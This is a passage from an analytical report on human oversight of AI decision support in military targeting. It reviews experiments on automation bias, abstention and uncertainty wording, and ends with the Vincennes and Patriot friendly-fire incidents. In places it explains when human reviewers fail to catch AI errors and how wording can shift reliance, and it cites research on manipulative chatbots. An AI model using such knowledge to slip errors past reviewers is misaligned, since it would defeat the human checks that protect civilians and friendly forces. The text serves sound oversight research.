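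The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to use. They appear to show that both groups rejected nearly half of the good advice they got, but they seem to include participants who were already right and had no reason to change their answers. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 tasks, their 229 unchanged answers would make up almost nine in ten of those tasks, which is believable only if most of these cadets had been right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups therefore does not follow from these counts.

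The 8.3% figure also covers only people who gave up a right answer. It leaves out those who made the same mistake as the AI on their own and then had it confirmed by the advice, although an approval gate should stop those errors too. If cadets' first answers in the test were wrong 23% of the time, as they were in practice, then in 100 tasks with wrong advice, about 23 cadets would start with the AI's mistake and about eight more would adopt it. They would therefore miss about 31 of the 100 errors. That is worse than the reviewer in the earlier strike example who passed 10% of civilian objects, but much better than the one who passed 90%. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

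### From a classroom survey to a headquarters

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they call for similar tests on serving officers and sergeants. The cadets in the study had not yet spent years using a tool that is nearly always right, or worked a night shift during an offensive. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and wrong answers harmed nobody. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but fatigue and pressure from a commander could make them less careful.

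The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the interval matters little because the aircraft pictures did not change and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so. If a little knowledge of AI goes with more reliance on it, even a small rise in what the public knows could change how much the comparison group relies on AI. A survey of students in 2025 might have shown a larger or smaller gap between them and the cadets.

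It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They scored much higher on the index of AI background (0.41, against 0.25 for the public), and Kahn and colleagues suggest that their training may explain the result. But in a statistical model that included AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, only being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cause could be military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or how seriously cadets take a survey sent by their course director.

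Two features of the design probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in use. First, the advice was wrong half the time. An attentive participant could notice the errors on the easier pictures and start to discount the adviser, but a system with that record would never have passed the trials required before fielding. Second, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas on Maven's screen the software's label is already on the image when the analyst looks at it. Researchers have tested deciding first as a remedy for automation bias, so the West Point cadets already had that protection.

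Civilian results can be much worse. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a faulty answer. This is a second-hand account of a different task, so the figure is not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3%, but it is a reason not to treat the cadets' rate as typical of people who work with AI.

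### Soldiers who preferred human advice

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky report two experiments with 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then tested how it affected decisions about strikes. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. A reader commented there that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario.

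The soldiers were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias and that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract reports that explanations reduced aversion, not that they eliminated it, and that they led soldiers to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

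This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a bad target, because the comparison is between two sources of information, not between right and wrong recommendations. If soldiers reject a tenth of the software's proposals they would otherwise have approved, but can't tell which ones are bad, they stop only a tenth of the bad strikes and lose a tenth of the good ones. Their reluctance would count as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if it were greater than the software's accuracy warrants. If the software is less reliable than an intelligence officer, approving fewer of its targets is sensible.

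The result on explanations has the same problem, because more approvals for the AI's targets are an improvement only if the explanations help soldiers pick out the good ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites evidence from civilian research that explanations can make people accept recommendations more often even when the recommendations are wrong. An armed force that adds explanations to overcome its soldiers' distrust may therefore increase automation bias. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in the same replica and checking whether soldiers who see explanations reject more of them.

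One commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether soldiers act differently when they know researchers are studying them. That seems likely in any experiment on approving strikes, and it would tend to make people look more careful than they are on an ordinary shift.

Some people may not use the advice at all. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an experiment that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The findings suggest that people do not always take a decision-support tool's output into account, although most researchers assume that they do. Someone who ignores the tool will not be misled by its mistakes but will also miss its warnings, so a safeguard that gives correct warnings could still fail to change what soldiers do.

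### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Making the software more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 200 labels and found them all correct has learned, rightly in nearly every case, that checking is a waste of time.

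*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues that human supervision has a limited capacity, notes that inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better version makes only ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch four, so six get through. The better software is still safer, but the reviewers now miss most of its errors, and anyone who assumes they still catch 80% will expect two to get through instead of six. If the headquarters also uses the new software to process four times as many targets, 24 errors get through, more than before the upgrade.

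Rare errors are also hard to study. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, each participant would have to judge about 1,000 cases to see ten errors. The aircraft experiment showed each person only ten pictures. The rates it measured therefore apply to a system that people have good reason to doubt, and a force can't assume they hold for one that has been right all week.

People can also make mistakes when a system gives no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that alerts users to dangerous prescriptions. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply. But participants missed errors that the software did not flag, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference to either kind of error, which surprised the researchers.

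The West Point experiment could not test the first kind of failure, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answer. That failure may be the more dangerous kind in targeting. If a collateral-damage check finds no protected site near the warehouse, the analyst has no recommendation to question and little reason to look for a school missing from the database.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

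Asking people to judge before they see the AI's recommendation is the remedy with the clearest support. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants in criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Some saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgement and others saw it afterwards. Wrong assessments affected participants' judgements, especially when participants saw them before judging. *AI Watchdog* concludes that, for one-off decisions in general, making people commit to a judgement or temporarily withholding information reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

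*AI Watchdog* cites a test in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three methods of this kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The task may partly explain the failure. Someone identifying an aircraft can compare its wings and tail with a guide and reach an answer they can defend, but someone predicting violence has nothing as definite to check. Judging what a warehouse is used for probably falls between the two, and is closer to the psychiatric case when the only evidence is a picture of the roof.

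People also dislike the method. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In a headquarters that processes hundreds of targets a day, that frustration would build quickly. Analysts might type a hasty first answer just to see the software's, and the log would still record two independent judgements. The burden would be smaller if analysts had to answer first only for houses, schools and other objects where a mistake would do the most harm.

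### Required checks

Another approach is to make people verify a recommendation before they approve it, but how well they do this depends on how hard the checking is. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link to a dated photograph of the warehouse might meet that condition, but a 40-page folder would not, because reading it amounts to doing the analysis again.

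Better displays may help less than their users believe. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how well people find mistakes in the work of AI agents. Participants who reviewed a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An armed force could therefore overrate such a display if it measured only speed and user satisfaction.

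Reviews differ on how much verification can achieve. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies tested by then, including those based on verification, had little success. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent checks. Both findings can be right if even the most effective designs help only a little.

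### Planted errors and training

An organisation can also add known errors and see whether its staff catch them. The closest evidence comes from training. *Check the box!*, a study of AI that screens job applicants, cites earlier experiments in which people who met system errors in an initial training session later checked the system more and showed less automation bias. These results support putting errors into exercises, but they do not establish that the effect lasts for months or that planting errors in live work would keep people alert.

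Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. If an exercise includes 50 false targets and the staff reject 40, their catch rate is 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That estimate is still much better than a guess, and whether an approval gate is worth having depends on the catch rate. The planted errors must resemble real ones, such as a database entry that has every field filled in but is three years old. An obvious error, such as a tank labelled as a bus, would show only whether reviewers were paying any attention. Exercises are safer than live operations for this kind of test, because a target planted in a live operation would need a reliable block between approval and any weapon.

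The evidence for general teaching about AI is weaker. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but selection could also explain them. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a one-hour briefing could give people who know nothing about AI just enough knowledge to trust it too much, though this is a guess because nobody in that study took a course. A course that includes the system's own mistakes would at least show people what kinds of errors to look for.

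Most of these remedies come from short experiments on civilians. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which disconnect it from how people supervise AI at work. The criticism applies even more to targeting, where a reviewer may work with the same system for months and seldom learn which approvals were mistakes, whereas participants in the aircraft experiment got feedback during practice.

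## Experiments on how people respond to stated doubt and to silence

When a system's chance of error is high, designers can have it display that doubt or withhold its answer. Both approaches rely on users to respond well. In experiments, people often fail to check an answer marked "60%" more carefully than one marked "95%", and people who get no answer often decide worse than they would have without the software.

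### The fixed words of US intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies had to explain their doubts to readers long before they used AI. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees those agencies, is better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of words, each tied to a range:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
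|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive is still in force. In recent guidance on judging an enemy's will to fight, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tells analysts to follow the directive, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

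Readers don't reliably share these definitions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. When probabilities are expressed in words, readers also tend to underestimate high ones and overestimate low ones, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. If an analyst writes that a building is "very likely" a school, the commander may therefore think the chance is smaller than the analyst meant.

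Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's words on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from real US intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers had in mind. Some saw only the words. Others were also given the official ranges, either in a linked table, in text that appeared when they hovered over the word, or in brackets after the word. Participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average with words alone and by 66% with brackets. The link and the hover text made little difference.

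Two Canadian defence researchers, Mandel and Irwin (2021), thought this score was too harsh, because a reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% was entirely inside the official range but scored only 60%. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, they rescored the answers without that penalty and got 51% for words alone, 60% for the link or the hover text and 82% for brackets. The formats ranked in the same order as before, so printing the range is an easy improvement. But some people in the brackets group still gave a different answer from the official one in front of them. The test also measured only whether readers understood the writer, so it doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

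Even readers who know the definitions may need a more precise probability to decide on a strike. In the earlier example with invented costs, an unreviewed strike required 95% confidence if no reviewer was available and 99% if a perfect one was. "Almost certain" covers both thresholds, but a force that requires 99% treats striking a civilian object by mistake as about five times as bad as a force that requires 95% does.

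### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood.

Suppose two warehouses are each 70% likely to be military. Analysts have last week's photographs and several conflicting reports about the first, but only a three-year-old picture of the second. A new photograph would probably change the second estimate more, so the second warehouse is the better case to defer to another sensor, but analysts couldn't tell this from the 70% alone.

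In practice, separating probability from confidence has worked badly. NIU (2024), which the US National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 and the government later released, describes agencies that define confidence levels differently, analysts who seem to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers who don't understand what the levels mean. It argues that the same facts determine both probability and confidence. Its example of a nonsensical judgement is that an invasion will "almost certainly" come tomorrow, with low confidence. If the evidence is that weak, the probability should be lower. Similarly, the age of the three-year-old photograph of the warehouse with the trucks should lower the probability itself.

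Showing likelihood and confidence in the sources on separate scales might help. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, after the White House was dissatisfied with the quality of intelligence. The National Intelligence University adds that the experiment used letters for confidence in the sources. The DIA dropped the experiment, but a screen could easily show "70%, one source, three years old".

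AI makes the vocabulary more confusing because a classifier's "85% confidence" is what the directive calls a likelihood. An analyst trained on the directive could mistake it for a statement about the evidence. Calling the figure the "chance that this label is right" would avoid that.

### Percentages, labels and first-person doubt

Some ordinary users also misread AI confidence. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation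 of where the numbers came from.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, who each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with no indicator, a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons showing sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people rated the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiment can't show which format would prevent a bad decision.

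Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that people who get feedback can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures. In their model, people adjust both their general trust in the AI and the weight they give to its stated confidence after each case. A targeting analyst who seldom finds out which labels were wrong has little chance to learn this correction.

Other formats also have drawbacks. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. They also cite 2024 research by Kim and colleagues on first-person doubt, where a language model begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but...". This can reduce over-reliance, but the effect is very sensitive to the wording. A supplier could therefore change how often analysts follow the system by changing a few words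 in an update, without changing its accuracy.

Colour codes have less support, because none of these comparisons isolates the effect of colour. A red, amber and green display also has the same weakness as "likely" and "very likely", since someone has to choose where amber ends and the reader can't see how close a case is to that boundary.

### When the software leaves the decision to a clinician

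The mathematics of deferral usually assumes that people who receive a deferred case decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US hospital clinicians. Each reviewed nine real cases of acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every cause. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were wrong, plus a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect filter. These are the results for the causes where the AI's score was one of those the filter would hide:

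| | No AI | AI score shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other causes. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change from that baseline.

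*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment on wildlife photographs, found that it helped to tell people the AI had deferred without showing them its guess. They classified 61.9% of the deferred images correctly, compared with 58.4% when they had no information from the AI. The researchers think people concentrated harder because they inferred that the image was difficult. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy.

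In the wildlife experiment, the AI gave either its whole answer or none of it, while in the clinical experiment it gave answers for some causes and not others. Targeting software would often resemble the clinical case. Suppose a collateral-damage tool reports "no school" and "no clinic" near the warehouse and defers on whether anyone lives next door. A hurried officer could take the missing answer as a third "no". A safer design would mark the third question as unanswered and block approval until someone answers it, though neither experiment tested this design.

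### The October 2026 study of abstention

Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their study, 455 online participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each scenario had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they were right.

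In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available." on two randomly chosen decisions among the third to sixth. Participants in that group had read that the AI would give advice when its input was judged to be beneficial. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option to everyone, always a different one from the participant's own choice, and the researchers counted how many people switched to it. They compared the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest with the other 340:

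| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden on self-rated experts (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden on others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the drop among the others was not significant on its own. How people responded to abstention varied with how skilled they believed they were, and was not predicted by their actual accuracy.

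Wolczynski and colleagues explain the result by mental burden. Confident people tire from weighing each recommendation against their own view, and a few silences give them a rest. People who feel unsure get no such relief, because they still have to solve the problem with less help. The data fit this explanation, but in the researchers' own model, lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point rise in self-rated experts' acceptance. Participants also reported their burden only at the end.

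Another complication is that the study compared silence with advice that was sometimes pointless. On two decisions where one group got silence, the AI in the comparison group recommended the other good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers looked for signs that these extra disagreements had put the experts off and found none.

### Whether silence makes the remaining answers too persuasive

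If an AI stays silent on hard cases, people may assume it is right whenever it does answer. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence that abstention raised the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. But the AI in their experiment abstained at random and all of its advice was correct, so the experiment could not measure whether people would have accepted more wrong advice, which is what matters for safety.

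Some extra trust is reasonable when abstention works, because the remaining answers are more accurate. That trust becomes dangerous when conditions change and abstention no longer filters out wrong answers, as happened with heavy cloud in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues. Users would still see the system sometimes decline to answer, and could take that as proof of caution while many of its remaining answers were wrong. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to plant wrong answers among those the system gives, with and without abstention, and compare how many of these errors people catch.

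US intelligence analysts can withhold a judgement less freely than software can. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. When software defers a case to an analyst, the analyst must therefore still give the commander an estimate and state the reasons for doubt.

### When warnings come too often

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after receiving too many of them. The abstention study contains a small example of the same process with advice. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, those who got advice every time accepted 56.7% of it early in the session and 41.4% later. In the group with abstentions, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The decline occurred within a session of about 15 minutes, and bad advice can't explain it because every recommendation was sound. However, the sample was small and the decline was only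 marginally significant.

Evidence from hospitals suggests the same. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which large numbers of alerts made clinicians substantially less likely to accept them. They also cite a field study of radiologists in three departments. In two of the departments, the radiologists stopped using the AI's results because they found weighing them too demanding.

Dismissing alarms can also be sensible when most of them have been false. The boat-motion check described earlier could raise about 120 false alarms for every real one. A guard who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every attack. If investigating each alarm took five minutes, finding one attacker would take about ten hours. A better detector would improve these numbers, as would a simple second test that removes most of the false alarms before a person sees them,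 but telling guards to be more vigilant would not. Raising the alarm threshold also helps, but it lets some attackers through.

### Design advice for intelligence analysts

In *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, reviewed this research for analysts who will work with large AI models. The review's evidence comes from other people's studies, because the interviews it proposes with analysts at four national laboratories had not taken place when it came out.

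The most relevant experiment compared words with visual displays as ways to convey uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly more to differences in the words, but they responded inconsistently to every format. In another experiment, an AI assistant for medical data flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for both sides. Experts then reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, although how well they corrected the AI's labels depended on how relevant its arguments were. In a third, novices slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw how uncertain a prediction was.

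Drawing on the literature, Dreslin and Baweja mainly advise that a system explain why it is unsure and what the doubt affects, and that its displays stay simple, since complicated ones can become less useful. They cite a 2020 article for the first recommendation but don't give a sample size or an effect. The recommendation is still plausible, because an analyst would know what to do next after reading "the photograph is three years old" but not after reading "71%". They don't recommend a particular format, and suggest a controlled experiment to compare formats by trust, reliance and accuracy.

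### Civilian tasks, time pressure and rank

Apart from the comparison of words and displays for intelligence analysts, these experiments used civilian tasks or members of the public. Wintle and colleagues used real intelligence statements, but their readers had no decision to make. The finance, chatbot and wildlife studies put no one in danger, and the clinicians treated patients on a screen.

Time pressure could make the results worse. Dreslin and Baweja list it as one influence on trust in AI, and cite a study in which people relied more on AI for complex, uncertain tasks but were worse at judging when to rely on it. An officer with two minutes may not open a table of definitions or read why the system is unsure. A range printed beside the word takes almost no time to read, so it may keep more of its advantage under a deadline than a long explanation would.

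The clinicians' results suggest that rank might also matter. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who usually work under a physician's supervision, lost 18 percentage points of accuracy when they saw the AI's mostly wrong scores, while physicians lost 10. Deferral recovered 13 of the 18 points for the first group but only 2 of the 10 for the physicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, and length of training could explain them as easily as rank. In a headquarters, a junior analyst who receives a deferred case may also have to tell a superior that the target isn't ready, and none of these experiments put anyone in that position.

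## Incidents in air defence, and AI-assisted target lists in Gaza

Nobody was under attack in these experiments, and nobody died. Investigations of real incidents partly make up for this, because they can reconstruct how a failure happened, sometimes second by second. They can't be used to measure how often safeguards succeed, since armed forces seldom investigate cases where a crew rightly holds fire. For example, the US warship Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 fighter over the Persian Gulf on 2 July 1988, and the encounter gets one sentence in the official report on what another American ship did the next day.

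### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a study of the incident, the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. Aegis recorded its data on tape, and Navy investigators compared the tapes with what the crew remembered. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate. Aegis showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a Mode III identification code, which airliners use but an attacker could also send. It didn't show the type of aircraft, and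 Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do that.

The crew believed that an F-14 was diving at them. They took the aircraft for an F-14 because an operator had briefly picked up a different code, one that Iranian F-14s were known to use. He had aimed his equipment at Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, and it would keep receiving signals from there unless someone re-aimed it by hand. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator never picked it up again, but the F-14 label stayed. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but no one else in the control room questioned the label.

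The report of a dive came from a petty officer who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own readout would have shown it climbing. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout on his own console, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought the most likely explanation was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack dismisses evidence that doesn't fit.

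Only seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, which left very little time to notice any of this. The captain had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and he spent most of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats. He received the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

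Crowe thought the false report was unlikely to have settled the issue, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Both defended the captain's decision, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Those verdicts deserve some caution, because the US military was judging its own people and didn't have the airliner's flight recorder. The finding on altitude is much stronger, because it rests on the ship's own tapes and goes against the crew.

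Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner. The investigation did not go that far. Aegis had the altitude right, and the crew acted on the opposite belief, so in effect they rejected correct machine data. But there is little sign that they distrusted the machine. The people who mattered most didn't look at it, and the F-14 label began with a signal that was probably genuine but that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft.

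### The Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews made the opposite mistake. The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both jets, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without causing casualties, according to a December 2004 US Army statement.

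*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an Army Research Laboratory project to explain how friendly-fire incidents had become almost inevitable. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the main combat phase. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly jets, an error rate of 18%.

That rate makes the system look far worse at telling friend from foe than it probably was. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. With so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft in the sky, a tiny error rate per flight was enough to make nearly a fifth of the engagements wrong. (Some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several, so the error rate per encounter is unknown.)

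Missile defence also leaves crews very little time. A missile that travels one kilometre a second and first appears 60 kilometres away arrives in a minute, and the interceptor needs part of that minute to reach it. The Patriot's operating protocol was therefore largely automatic, as a heavy missile attack would require, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. Over 25 years their job had shifted from operating the system to something much like supervision with a veto. The public findings don't establish what each crew did in the final seconds, and the Defense Science Board acknowledged that the data were often insufficient to determine causes.

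Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training didn't cover it. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its crews worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills crews needed to track aircraft had weakened because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

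Hawley calls this automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too heavily, since in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do. They also had few other sources of information to check against. The system that exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery's link even to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

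The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. It also recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios that included events they hadn't been briefed on. The Army reported changes to hardware, software and tactics by the end of 2004, and later tested a new software package meant to correct many of the faults. Hawley's team worked with the Army to redesign the operators' role and training.

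### Why one remedy can't fix both errors

After the Vincennes incident, a navy could reasonably tell its crews to trust the display over a shout from across the room. That instruction would have made things worse for the Patriot crews, because their display was wrong. The Defense Science Board asked for more human control after the Patriot losses, but the Vincennes crew already had it. They identified the aircraft, judged its course and chose to fire themselves.

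Training that only raises or lowers trust in the machine will therefore tend to exchange one error for the other. Both crews needed a second piece of evidence that didn't share the fault of the first. On the Vincennes this was easy to get, since an officer only had to glance at a number on his own console. Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing. The Patriot crew needed a working link to another radar or a reliable reply from the aircraft, which is a much bigger engineering job. A better altitude display would not have protected the Tornado if the software still classified it as a missile.

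### Limits that someone sets before the crisis

Abstention and human approval are hardest to use in air defence because the threat keeps moving while the system withholds an answer or the officer decides. A crew that gets no answer in time must still choose whether to fire, as in the earlier example of the missile and the airliner.

Delaying a decision to fire helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. The captain of the Vincennes had permission to engage at 20 miles, but held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, so waiting until it was about ten miles away gave him roughly two more minutes. The main new information he received in that time was the false report that the aircraft was diving.

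The alternative is to make part of the decision in advance by setting fixed limits on where, when and at what a system may fire. A limit on place could bar automatic fire into a corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to base. A limit on time could allow automatic operation only while there is warning of a missile raid. In 2003 there were nine missile engagements in 30 days, so batteries might have spent most of the war in a slower, non-automatic mode if they could have relied on getting the warning.

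A limit on target type works only if the system classifies targets correctly. The Patriots in Iraq had such a limit. They were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and could protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no general air-defence role. The limit failed because the software classified the two jets as missiles of the types they were allowed to shoot at. A corridor doesn't depend on the classifier in this way, because it needs only the aircraft's position.

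An absolute ban on firing into civilian air corridors would have saved Flight 655, which was inside a corridor 20 miles wide, three or four miles from the centre line. But such corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in one if it confused the target. A ban would therefore have given Iranian pilots a protected approach to American ships. A compromise would be to require a second check of altitude and identification for any track in a corridor, which would take seconds but leave the ship able to defend itself.

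A badly chosen default can also make mistakes more likely. The US task force in the region had told its ships to treat every track that started in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 was therefore presumed hostile from take-off, before anyone on the Vincennes had misread anything. Crist ordered that guidance corrected.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises a different problem, because a person at home or a suspected weapons store is usually a less urgent target than a missile a minute away. There is often time for a check, though commanders largely decide whether analysts get that time. The ICRC notes that militaries already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

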